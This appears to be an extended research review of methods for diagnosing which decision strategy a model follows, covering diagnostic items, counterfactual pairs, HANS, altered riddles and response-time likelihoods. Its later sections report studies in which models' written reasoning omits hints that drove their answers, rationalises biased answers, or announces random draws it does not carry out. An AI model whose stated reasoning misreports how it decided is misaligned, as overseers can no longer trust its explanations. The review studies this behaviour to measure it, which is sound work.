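| (+1, -1, 0, 0) | A | guess | A | .5 | 0 | .5 | .33 |
| (+1, 0, 0, 0) | A | A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 40 items, five have an average of .67, nine have .33, and the other 26 have 0 because all three rules give the same answer to them. A researcher who drew six items at random would have a 42% chance of missing all five of the best.

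The table also shows why step 5 is necessary. Suppose a researcher wants two items and the first two rows rank highest. Both separate take-the-best from the two additive rules, but neither separates the additive rules from each other. Step 5 would replace the second item with (+1, 0, -1, -1). For the two items, take-the-best then predicts A and A, the equal-weight rule predicts B and B, and the weighted additive rule predicts B and A.

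The result depends on the weights in step 1. With raw validities, the weighted additive and equal-weight rules both choose B on (+1, 0, -1, -1), so the item no longer separates them. The item (+1, -1, 0, 0) is safer because the weighted additive rule chooses A whenever the first cue weighs more than the second, while the equal-weight rule produces a tie and the answer is a guess. This item's average is lower because a single answer of A could be a guess, but guessing would give A on ten such items in a row less than once in a thousand tries.

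Adding other measures, such as response time, can change which items are useful. For cues with validities of .80, .70, .60 and .55, one of the six items the procedure selected was (0, 0, 0, +1). Every candidate strategy except random guessing chooses A on this item, but it is still useful because take-the-best must check all four cues before it finds a difference, which should make it unusually slow.

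In the simulation, classification from choices alone identified the right strategy in 76% of cases with the selected items and 42% with randomly drawn ones. Jekel and colleagues leave open whether the average is the best criterion for selecting items. The alternative is to pick the best item for each pair of candidate strategies, but seven candidates make 21 pairs, and a study of fixed length can repeat each of so many items only a few times.

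### Counterfactual pairs

A *counterfactual pair* consists of two items that differ in one chosen respect. The researcher works out which strategies would give different answers to the two items, then checks whether the model's answers differ.

For example, (+1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (+1, -1, -1, -1) when the three weaker cues turn against A. Take-the-best must keep answer A, because it stops at the first cue both times. The weighted additive rule must switch to B, because its sum falls from +.40 to -.20. (It also switches with raw validities or Bayesian weights.)

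Birnbaum (2010) calls the first of these predictions *priority dominance*. If an attribute with priority decides a choice, no change in the other attributes should reverse it. Birnbaum also describes *integrative independence*, which means that if neither of two changes reverses a choice alone, they cannot reverse it together. Take-the-best has both properties, but a weighted sum can violate the second, as four items from the running example show.

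| Item | Weighted sum | TTB | WADD | EQW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (+1, 0, 0, 0) | +.40 | A | A | A |
| (+1, -1, 0, 0) | +.10 | A | A | guess |
| (+1, 0, -1, 0) | +.20 | A | A | guess |
| (+1, -1, -1, 0) | -.10 | A | B | B |

The weighted additive rule still chooses A when either the second or the third cue is turned against A, but it chooses B when both are. The last two rows differ only in the second cue, so that cue must cause any switch from A to B between them.

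If an agent reliably switches, the changed cues affect its answer, and we can rule out any strategy that ignores them. But the switch doesn't show how the agent combines the cues. The equal-weight rule also switches between (+1, 0, 0, 0) and (+1, -1, -1, -1), and so would an agent that chose B whenever three cues favoured B.

Keeping answer A is even weaker evidence. Take-the-best predicts it, but so does the weighted sum with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, which matches take-the-best on every item of this kind. An agent that always answers A would pass too, unless the researcher also swaps the two options.

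One pair is also too few when the agent makes errors. With an execution error rate of .10 and independent errors, an agent using take-the-best will switch from A to B by accident on 9% of pairs, while an agent using the weighted additive strategy will switch on 81%. Over 20 pairs, the first will average about 2 switches and the second about 16.

Changing a single factor is easy with a list of cues, but harder in a realistic setting. Cherep and colleagues describe earlier work in which they intercepted web pages before they reached shopping agents and altered the price, the rating or a nudge (a design feature that steers the choice). The agents responded to all three far more strongly than human shoppers did. This shows that these features influence the agents' choices, but not which rule the agents use to combine them. An agent that adds up price and rating would respond to both, and so would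 one that goes by price on some products and by rating on others.

### Items on which the heuristic is wrong

An *adversarial item* is one on which a suspected heuristic gives a wrong answer. In the running example, take-the-best chooses A on (+1, -1, -1, -1), although the Bayesian probability that B is better is 61%. An item can be diagnostic without being adversarial. For example, (+1, -1, 0, 0) helps distinguish take-the-best from the equal-weight rule, even though take-the-best answers it correctly.

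Adversarial items are convenient because the researcher needs to know only the heuristic and the correct answer, not the full set of rival strategies, which would be hard to write down for a language task. But when the model answers correctly, the researcher learns little about what it did instead. It could have used the normative algorithm or another heuristic that happens to work on that item.

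The best-known set of such items in language research is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. Its task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were relying on overlap between the two sentences and wrote items to test three versions of this heuristic.

| Heuristic: answer "entails" if the hypothesis... | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) |
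| --- | --- | --- |
| uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

HANS contains 30,000 items generated from templates, and the heuristics give the right answer on half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The best of them, Google's BERT, scored 84% on MNLI's own test items. On HANS, it was nearly perfect on the items where the heuristics were right, but where they were wrong it scored no more than about 20% on any of the three types, compared with 50% for random guessing.

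Scoring so far below chance is informative. A model that simply couldn't parse the sentences should have guessed, but BERT was wrong consistently and in the direction that the heuristics predicted. The results are less clear about which heuristic it used, because the three are nested. A complete grammatical unit is also an unbroken stretch and also uses only words from the premise, so all three heuristics predict the same error on items of the last type. Only the first type isolates plain word overlap. (Scores on HANS also vary considerably between training runs of the same model.)

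Training on MNLI did little to prevent the models from learning the overlap heuristic. Among the training examples in which every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, 2,158 supported the heuristic and 261 contradicted it.

*Altered-rule tasks* apply the same idea to tasks that a model may have memorized. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For instance, they asked for two-digit sums in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100. A model that applies the familiar base-10 procedure would answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9. GPT-4 was right on nearly all two-digit sums in base 10 but on fewer than half in base 9. It often scored above chance on the altered tasks, so it wasn't merely reciting, but it scored lower than on the ordinary versions, which suggests that its procedures were partly specific to the familiar rules.

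### Riddles without a trick

More recent models still show the effect on some altered items. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday. A model that works from the content should find the altered version easy, while one that responds to the riddle format should look for a trick.

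Fascendini and colleagues gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. They also gave both versions to 100 people, each of whom answered six items.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, and 90.8% of the errors on those riddles came from inventing a trick where none was needed. The scoring was lenient, since a trick answer counted as correct if it resolved the question.

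The models' memory of the originals seems to be part of the cause. When Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue, some reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered copy. A general weakness at reading questions wouldn't produce that pattern.

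These results don't show that the models always respond to form alone. They gave trick answers to 82.7% of the original riddles but to 49.7% of the altered ones, so removing the trick changed how they answered in many cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted on most items. The percentages are a poor guide to how today's best models would do, because none of the tested models used extended reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering) and newer models have since replaced several of them.

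### When failure means a lack of skill

A model can fail an altered item because it relies on a heuristic or because it can't do the altered task at all. To tell these apart, researchers need a second item that requires the same skill but doesn't trigger the heuristic.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, built such controls. One well-known puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. Every meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts keeps the same remainder when divided by 3. To end with one colour, the other two counts must reach zero together, so their difference must be divisible by 3 from the start. Here the differences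 are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can't all end up the same colour.

Malek and colleagues changed 13 to 15, which makes the answer obviously yes, because the purple and yellow chameleons, now equal in number, can pair off and all turn maroon. They then wrote a control with the same logic but a different story, in which 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans change allegiance when they meet.

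They simplified 97 puzzles in this way and wrote controls for 64 of them. The models did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the simplified ones, often repeating steps from the original solution. Every model did better on the controls than on the simplified puzzles, so at least some of the failures came from recognising the famous version rather than from inability. Some of the models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, used extended reasoning, so extended reasoning didn't remove the problem in that generation.

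*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) reports how image generators handled 198 prompts based on 33 rules. Each rule has one or two ordinary versions and four or five altered ones, such as gravity that pulls to the left. Most models scored low on the altered rules, but models that followed the ordinary rules better often followed the altered ones better too. Some of the low scores therefore probably reflect a lack of skill at drawing what any rule requires.

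*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about the consequences of a counterfactual premise. All six scored well below perfect. But working out a long chain of consequences is hard whether or not the premise is true, so a low score alone isn't evidence of any particular heuristic. It would be evidence if the model did well on matched questions with true premises, or if its errors were the ones a specific heuristic would produce.

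HANS passes the second of these tests. To check whether the models could learn the task, McCoy and colleagues also added similar items to the training data, and performance on HANS improved greatly. The original failures therefore came mainly from what the models had learned, not from a fixed limit on what they could represent.

### Unusual items and leaked answers

Diagnostic items are often unusual and may provoke a strategy that the agent doesn't normally use. There is some evidence for this in people. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* reports that people make trade-offs when a choice between gambles is easy. Brandstätter and colleagues had likewise limited their heuristic to difficult choices. In another set of 450 problems, the heuristic beat its rivals by at least 16 percentage points where the expected values were nearly equal, but it was barely better than chance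 where one was about six times the other. A change of strategy on easy choices doesn't explain Hilbig's results, because he left out pairs in which one expected value was more than twice the other.

Jekel and colleagues worry about a related effect, that people may drop a strategy after noticing that it does badly on the items in the experiment. They suggest mixing in ordinary items as distractors. Their 60 diagnostic items take a person only five to 15 minutes, which leaves time for the distractors. A language model that sees each item in a fresh conversation can't adapt this way, but one that sees all the items in a single prompt might.

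Distractors don't help if the model reacts to something in the item itself. A network could use take-the-best whenever the cues agree and a weighted sum whenever they conflict. Its choices would match a weighted sum on every diagnostic item and fit both strategies on the rest. A researcher can make the diagnostic items look ordinary, for example by presenting the four cues as parts of a normal loan application, but would need evidence other than the model's choices to detect this switch.

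Published test items can also end up in a model's training data. Remembering the original riddles made the altered versions harder, but a model that has also seen an altered version and its answer can pass the test without any change in how it handles other riddles. For the same reason, a model's high score on HANS today would be weak evidence of its strategy.

In another part of their work, Malek and colleagues generated random problems in counting, logic and travel planning instead of using fixed items. The four-cue design also allows random generation, since each of the 40 patterns can take any number of cover stories. This prevents a model from memorising particular answers but not from learning the template, which is roughly what happened when McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like items to the training data. It is therefore safer to keep some templates private.

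Altered items can also be ambiguous. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), two annotators reworded riddles to fix this after looking at answers from the models they planned to test. They could accept a riddle once the models agreed on the correct answer for the right reasons. This removes badly worded items, but it also favours items the models can already solve, which could hide the failures the test is meant to find. Checking the wording with people or with different models would avoid this.

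### Representative samples answer a different question

Brandstätter and colleagues anticipated the criticism that their problems were not diagnostic. They argued that someone can always design problems on which a given model of choice fails, so they used existing sets instead of picking problems themselves. Other researchers had built several of these sets to support the rival theories.

That is a good defence against the charge of choosing favourable items, but neutral items can still fail to separate the candidate strategies. In Şimşek's median dataset, a random sample of 100 pairs would contain only about four pairs on which the first distinguishing cue and the whole weighted sum disagree.

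*Representative sampling* means drawing items with the frequencies they have in the environment of interest. It's the right method for estimating how accurate a model will be in use. Jekel and colleagues give the example of judging whether people are overconfident, which can't be done with a test made of trick questions that rarely come up in real life. Researchers often don't know the true frequencies and give every possible item the same chance of being drawn, as Jekel and colleagues did in their simulation.

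*Diagnostic sampling* is meant to identify which strategy produced the answers, but it gives a misleading picture of accuracy. In the running example, take-the-best departs from the Bayesian answer on two of the 40 items, or 5% of cases if all items are equally common. A test of only those two items would distinguish the two strategies, but it would make take-the-best look always wrong.

To find out how much the strategy matters, a researcher needs diagnostic items to identify it and representative items to estimate how often it leads to a different decision. The severity of errors matters as well as their frequency, because a rare error can have severe consequences, as Jekel and colleagues note. The frequencies can also change after training. If a lender moves into a new market where the best cue often conflicts with the other three, a loan model that uses take-the-best will make more errors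 there, even though its strategy hasn't changed.

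## Response times, information search and stated reasons

Take-the-best and the weighted sum with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 make the same choice on every item with yes-or-no cues. But they differ in how many cues they read and how much confidence they imply, and a researcher can look for both differences in measures other than the choice.

### Choices, times and confidence in one likelihood

Glöckner extended Bröder and Schiffer's classification into the multiple-measure maximum likelihood method. In this method, each candidate strategy must predict a choice, a relative response time and a relative level of confidence for every item type.

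*Implementation of the Multiple-Measure Maximum Likelihood strategy classification method in R* (Jekel, Nicklisch and Glöckner, 2010) shows how to derive these predictions. Take-the-best looks up a cue for option A, looks it up for option B and compares the two. It repeats these three steps until a cue decides, then chooses, so it takes 4 steps if the first cue decides and 10 if the third does. Its confidence is the validity of the deciding cue. A weighted sum always takes the same number of steps, and its confidence depends on the size of the sum. The table applies these rules to three items on which both strategies choose A.

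| Item | Steps, take-the-best | Steps, 8-4-2-1 sum | Confidence, take-the-best | Confidence, 8-4-2-1 sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (+1, -1, -1, 0) | 4 | constant | .90 | 2 |
| (+1, 0, 0, -1) | 4 | constant | .90 | 7 |
| (0, 0, +1, -1) | 10 | constant | .70 | 1 |

The researcher converts each column into *contrasts* by rescaling its numbers so that they add up to zero and have a range of 1. The steps 4, 4 and 10 become -.33, -.33 and +.67, and a constant column becomes all zeros. Only the pattern matters, so the researcher doesn't need to know how many milliseconds a step takes.

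The likelihood of a strategy is then a product of three terms:

L = [product over item types of C(n, h) × (1 - ε)^h × ε^(n - h)]
× [product over answers of N(x_T; μ_T + R_T t_T, σ_T)]
× [product over answers of N(x_C; μ_C + R_C t_C, σ_C)]

The first term is the binomial likelihood of the choices, as before. In the second, x_T is the logarithm of a response time, t_T is the strategy's contrast for that item, and N(x; m, s) is the height of a normal curve:

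N(x; m, s) = e^(-(x - m)² / (2s²)) / √(2πs²)

The method uses logarithms because response times are skewed, with a few very long ones. It estimates the average μ_T, the spread σ_T and the scaling factor R_T from the data. R_T measures how strongly the times follow the predicted pattern and can't be negative. The third term does the same for confidence. A strategy that predicts differences in both measures has seven free parameters, while random guessing has four, so the comparison again uses BIC.

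Suppose an agent answers 20 items of each type and chooses A on 57 of the 60. It typically takes 2 seconds on the first two types and 3 seconds on the third, and within each type the log times have a standard deviation of .40. The researcher hasn't measured confidence. The choices fit both strategies equally well, so the times have to decide. Take-the-best reproduces the averages exactly with R_T = ln 3 - ln 2 = .41, which leaves a variance of .160. The weighted sum has to fit one average to all three types, which raises the variance to .197. The difference in log-likelihood is

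(60/2) × ln(.197/.160) = 6.2

so -2 ln L is about 12.3 points lower for take-the-best. Its extra parameter costs ln N. That is 1.8 points if N counts the three item types once for each of the two measures, and 4.8 if it counts all 120 observations. Take-the-best wins either way.

If the third type had taken 2.45 seconds instead of 3, the advantage would have been only 3.3 points, and the winner would have depended on the choice of N. The smaller N worked better in Glöckner's simulations. The simulations also showed that weak effects on time bias the method towards the strategy that predicts no difference, although extra measures reduced misclassification overall.

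Answers on the third type could also be slow because the evidence there is weakest. The first type helps to rule this out. Its weighted sum is only 2, compared with 7 for the second type, so an agent that slows down on close decisions should take longer on the first type than on the second. The agent in the example does not. This check matters for one of Glöckner's own candidate strategies, a network model of intuitive judgement called parallel constraint satisfaction. It makes the same choices as the weighted additive rule on his items but takes longest when the best cue conflicts with all the others.

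### What replaces time in a network

A network that receives all four cues at once and answers immediately gives no useful response times. Its forward pass, the single run of computation from input to output, goes through the same layers whichever cue determines its answer, so it can't finish early even if it does something like take-the-best internally.

Output probabilities might substitute for confidence. If the network gives A a probability of 90% on both (+1, 0, 0, -1) and (+1, -1, -1, 0), that fits take-the-best, whereas the Bayesian weights would give 86% and 49%. This test works only if the probabilities still reflect the evidence after training. If the network puts 99% on every answer, its probabilities can't be used to identify its strategy. Comparing (+1, 0, 0, 0) with (0, 0, 0, +1) is one check, since the probability of A should be 90% on the first and 60% on the second under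 either strategy.

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers can write more for some items than for others. It writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token requires another forward pass. The logarithm of the number of tokens could therefore replace log response time in the formula. Jekel, Nicklisch and Glöckner allow any measure whose distribution is known and for which every candidate strategy makes a prediction.

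### Does longer reasoning mean more steps?

There is decent evidence that models reason at greater length on harder tasks. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites earlier work in which reasoning length correlated with human response times on seven reasoning tasks, with coefficients between .34 and .89. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive skills, token use grew roughly exponentially with item difficulty for nearly every model.

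Question length can account for part of such a correlation. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), human response times correlated at .67 with item length, so the analysis removed the effect of length first. The correlation with human times remained clear for some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) found that changing the reasoning-effort setting of two GPT-OSS models barely affected the match with human times. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports no general match on a task with invented words, where only o4-mini used more tokens when people took longer.

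The most direct challenge comes from an experiment in which the correct number of steps was known. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a network from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Before giving a path, the network had to write out a trace of every operation of A*, a standard search algorithm. On new mazes from the same generator, it found a correct path for 80% of them, and the length of its trace roughly correlated with the number of operations A* needed. On mazes from a different generator, the correlation disappeared. On grids without walls, the easiest possible problems, it gave a valid path for only 5 out of 100 and sometimes kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

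Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, so a long trace may only mean that the problem is unfamiliar. The experiment is less decisive for large models that can solve such problems, since a network that fails on 95 out of 100 empty grids is hardly executing A* there. Still, it shows that a correlation with trace length on familiar problems isn't enough to identify a model's strategy.

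Even if response length reliably tracked difficulty, that wouldn't be enough to diagnose a strategy, because some items are harder than others under nearly every strategy. The length has to vary where one candidate strategy needs more steps and its rivals don't. The items should also be equally long and familiar, which is easy to arrange with four cues and a fixed cover story.

### Looking something up and using it

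Psychologists have long observed information search directly, an approach they call *process tracing*. In a typical experiment, each cue value is hidden behind a card on a screen and the participant opens the cards one by one. Someone using take-the-best should open the best cue for both options and stop if the two values differ. Someone using the equal-weight rule should open all the cards for one option and then all those for the other.

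For a language model agent, each card could be a query to a tool. A model that follows take-the-best on (+1, -1, -1, 0) would query the best cue for both options and then answer. These queries are easy to record, and they separate take-the-best from the 8-4-2-1 sum on every item where the options differ on an early cue.

Glöckner warns that such boards can change the strategy under study because they make people take in information piece by piece, which hinders quick overall impressions. He recommends less intrusive methods such as eye tracking. Similarly, a model that adds up four cues when they all appear in the prompt might stop after the first if it has to query each one separately.

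The standing objection to process tracing is that looking up information doesn't mean using it. A model might routinely query all four cues and then decide by the first. Its search would suggest a weighted sum even though its choices matched take-the-best. Researchers can test whether a cue affects the answer by changing the value the tool returns for it, as in the counterfactual pairs above.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured gathering and using evidence separately. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then names the biased one. Only the final answer counts. The researchers split each player's shortfall into two parts:

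sampling loss = success of the best possible player - success of perfect inference from this player's samples

inference loss = success of perfect inference from this player's samples - this player's actual success

The best possible player succeeds in 67.8% of games. People fell short of that rate by 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. Language models with extended reasoning lost more through sampling (5.1 points) than through inference (2.9). In the eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, it cut inference loss by 10.9 points but sampling loss by only 3.0. But one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, used more tokens on sampling rounds (about 8,000 to 12,000) than on final decisions (2,000 to 5,000).

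To describe the strategies, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a Bayesian inference model that allows for specific departures from Bayesian inference. One parameter determines whether the player overweights early or recent evidence. Another, κ, determines how strongly the accumulated evidence affects the final choice. At κ = 0 the evidence has no effect. If the player has perfect memory and no bias towards particular buttons, κ = 1 means choosing each button with a probability equal to its chance of being correct, and a very large κ means always choosing the most likely one. The weakest language models had κ values near zero, so the evidence they saw had little effect on their choices. Differences in κ accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss between models.

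In simulations, the fitting procedure recovered the parameters well, except that the memory parameter was hard to estimate for players who chose almost at random. The larger limitation is that the model treats every player as a distorted Bayesian. A player who picks the button with the most red results would also get a value of κ, and the output would not show that the player was using that heuristic. The fitted model predicted new choices better than each player's average choice frequencies did for all 38 players and settings, but most heuristics that use the evidence would also pass that test.

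### Reading the strategy from the reasoning

One way to diagnose a model's strategy is to read the reasoning it writes out. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) did this in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, using a puzzle with two natural methods of solution. Each problem lists several trials, giving the values (0 or 1) of 3 to 16 variables and the outcome for each trial. Two of the variables determine the outcome by a known logical function, and the model must identify them. It can use *permutation*, checking one pair at a time against all the trials, or *elimination*, going through the trials one at a time and ruling out the pairs that each trial contradicts.

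Both methods lead to the same answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Hu and colleagues had another language model read the reasoning and label the strategy. Its labels matched their own on 86 of 100 cases they had labelled by hand.

The DeepSeek and Qwen models tested mostly used permutation when there were three variables and moved to elimination as the number grew. The exceptions were XOR, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of the two variables is 1, and its opposite, XNOR. On these, the Qwen models almost always stayed with permutation, and the DeepSeek models shifted to elimination less than usual.

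Hu and colleagues explain this by saying that XOR trials rule out fewer pairs, which makes elimination less worthwhile. This is true compared with the most informative trials of other functions, but XOR trials rule out more pairs than AND trials on average when eight of 16 variables are 1 and all 120 pairs are equally likely. If the outcome is 1, AND leaves 28 pairs and XOR leaves 64. If the outcome is 0, AND leaves 92 and XOR leaves 56. The average number left is 77 for AND and 60 for XOR. A better explanation may be that XOR trials are harder to keep track of. The AND trial with outcome 1 removes eight variables from consideration, while the XOR trials remove pairs without removing any single variable.

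The study also counted the characters in the reasoning, as a possible analogue of response time. The counts rose with the number of variables and the number of trials, but both methods take more work as those increase, so we can't tell from length which one the model used. The evidence for the switch is the written reasoning, and it holds only if the models did what they wrote.

### When the written reasons leave out the real one

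In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call written reasoning *faithful* if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. The reasoning doesn't have to report every internal computation, but the answer must depend on the written steps. The researchers also ask for sound logic, although a model that reasons badly could describe its bad reasoning accurately.

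Most tests look for factors that the model's stated reasoning leaves out. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a hint that points to one answer, and keeps the cases where the model switched to that answer. In those cases the hint evidently affected the answer, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

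In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often (35.5%), then hints that gave the user's opinion (53.9%). A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an explanation given with the answer is much worse evidence of how the model decided than the reasoning before it.

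These percentages depend on how acknowledgements are classified. Young reports that three automatic classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The differences between hint types are probably more reliable than any single figure.

A model's reasoning can also mention a cue without acknowledging that the model acted on it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to adapt the answer. They placed the cue in either the user's message or a tool call result, and either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

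Every model stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also stated it less often when it had to infer the preference. The models could generally read the cues, since all 11 that took a separate test identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between user messages and tool results for seven models and widened it for four. An agent that searches for information gets its cues through tools, where its stated reasons are least complete.

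Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, ten times each. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and then whether the Salar is south of the river. It mostly answered no to both. It justified the first answer by comparing hemispheres, and the second by arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

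A pair counted as unfaithful only if the two questions differed in accuracy by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on that kind of question. The rates ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37%. These rates are compatible with the much worse results of the hint tests because they are shares of all pairs, while the hint tests count only cases in which the hint changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is the most likely explanation, partly because the bias was detectable in the models' internal states before the reasoning began, but they note that the order of the names might also affect which facts the model recalls.

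None of these tests directly shows whether the model took the steps it wrote down. A model may mention every relevant factor and still describe the wrong procedure. One model, for example, said it had added two numbers by carrying digits when it had partly used a different method. A more direct test is to edit the reasoning. If a model writes "the best cue favours A, so A", the researcher can change "favours A" to "favours B" and let the model continue from there. If it still answers A, that statement didn't determine the answer.

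### The strategy a model states and the one it plays

Stated and actual strategies are easiest to compare when the strategy is a set of probabilities, since many repeated choices then show whether the model follows it. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter the rest of the time. The models made each choice in a new conversation.

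When the models reasoned before answering, they almost always chose the more likely letter. Google's Gemma 4 did so in all 3,840 replies with unequal probabilities, although following the instruction would have produced the less likely letter about 666 times. Yet in 64.5% of its replies across the whole task, its reasoning contained phrases announcing the result of an imagined random draw. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning used such phrases in 82.2% of its replies across the task, but chose the less likely letter in only 46 of its 3,840 replies with unequal probabilities.

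The mismatch appears only in the frequencies, because any single draw may well produce the likelier letter. The models evidently understood the instruction, since Gemma 4 chose the less likely letter 663 times when it had a tool that returned random numbers.

Foster's second task was asymmetric matching pennies, a game between two players, Row and Column. Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Row does better when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they don't. Row's prize for matching on Top is k times a base prize, where k is 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, each player randomises so that the other has no reason to prefer either action. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects p + 2(1 - p) base prizes from Left and 2p + (1 - p) from Right. These are equal when p = 1/2, whatever the value of k.

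When k was 8, the models in Row's position, with reasoning and without the random-number tool, chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, though many had worked out that they shouldn't. Foster read a sample of replies in full, including 16 from Gemma 4 and 12 from Alibaba's Qwen3.8. In all 28, the model calculated the correct equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In one, the model noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top. A researcher who checked only whether the model could compute the normative answer, without reading the reasoning to the end, would have misjudged its strategy.

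Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts, so when k was 2, Gemma 4 chose Top in half of its replies as Row, which is also the equilibrium share.

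## How often behaviour points to the wrong strategy

Nobody can check a strategy label on a trained model by looking up the right answer. A *recovery simulation* gets round this by testing the classification method on agents whose strategy the researcher has chosen. It has four steps:

1. Pick a strategy from the candidate set and write a program that follows it on the planned items.
2. Add noise to the program's choices, for instance by reversing 10% of them at random.
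3. Run the classification method on the choices as if their origin were unknown.
4. Repeat this many times for every candidate. The share of cases in which the method names the right strategy is the *identification rate*.

A small case can be worked out by hand. Suppose the only candidates are take-the-best and the weighted additive rule with raw validities, which disagree on five of the 40 items in the running example. The simulated agent follows take-the-best with an error rate of .20 and answers ten items. The method selects whichever strategy predicts more of the choices.

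| Ten items | Right label | Tie | Wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn at random | 56.1% | 34.4% | 9.5% |
| All diagnostic | 96.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

A randomly chosen set of items has a 26% chance of containing none of the five diagnostic items, in which case the two strategies always tie. The researcher can see a tie but can't tell a wrong label from a right one. Most of the wrong labels here come from sets with a single diagnostic item, where one error is enough to change the label.

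### Items that cannot separate the candidates

Jekel and colleagues ran a much larger simulation to test their method of selecting items. The five candidate strategies were take-the-best, the equal-weight rule, the weighted additive rule (using validities minus .50 as weights), parallel constraint satisfaction and random guessing. Each simulated person answered six items ten times, making 60 choices, with error rates from 10% to 25%. They classified each simulated person using either choices alone or choices combined with noisy response times and confidence ratings. The table gives the identification rates, averaged over all strategies and noise levels.

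| Measures | Most diagnostic items | Representative items | Medium | Least diagnostic items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices | 76.1% | 41.6% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Choices and time | 93.4% | 80.5% | 63.6% | 35.5% |
| Choices, time and confidence | 92.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 80.7% |

The 18.4% is lower than the 20% expected from picking one of five labels at random, probably because Jekel and colleagues counted ties as failures. If the four real strategies agree on every item in a set, they fit any set of choices equally well, so the method can't single one out. It can still identify agents that guess. BIC favours guessing unless at least 36 of the 60 choices match the four strategies' shared prediction, which happens by luck for about 8% of guessers. The method identifies the other 92%, and since guessers are a fifth of the agents, that gives 18.4% overall. So the method seems to have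 recognised only the guessers, and most of its failures were ties rather than wrong labels.

Raising the error rate in the choices from 10% to 25% lowered the odds of a correct identification by 18%, while replacing the most diagnostic items with representative ones lowered them by 71%. A researcher who can't identify a model's strategy should therefore try more diagnostic items before trying to reduce noise in its answers.

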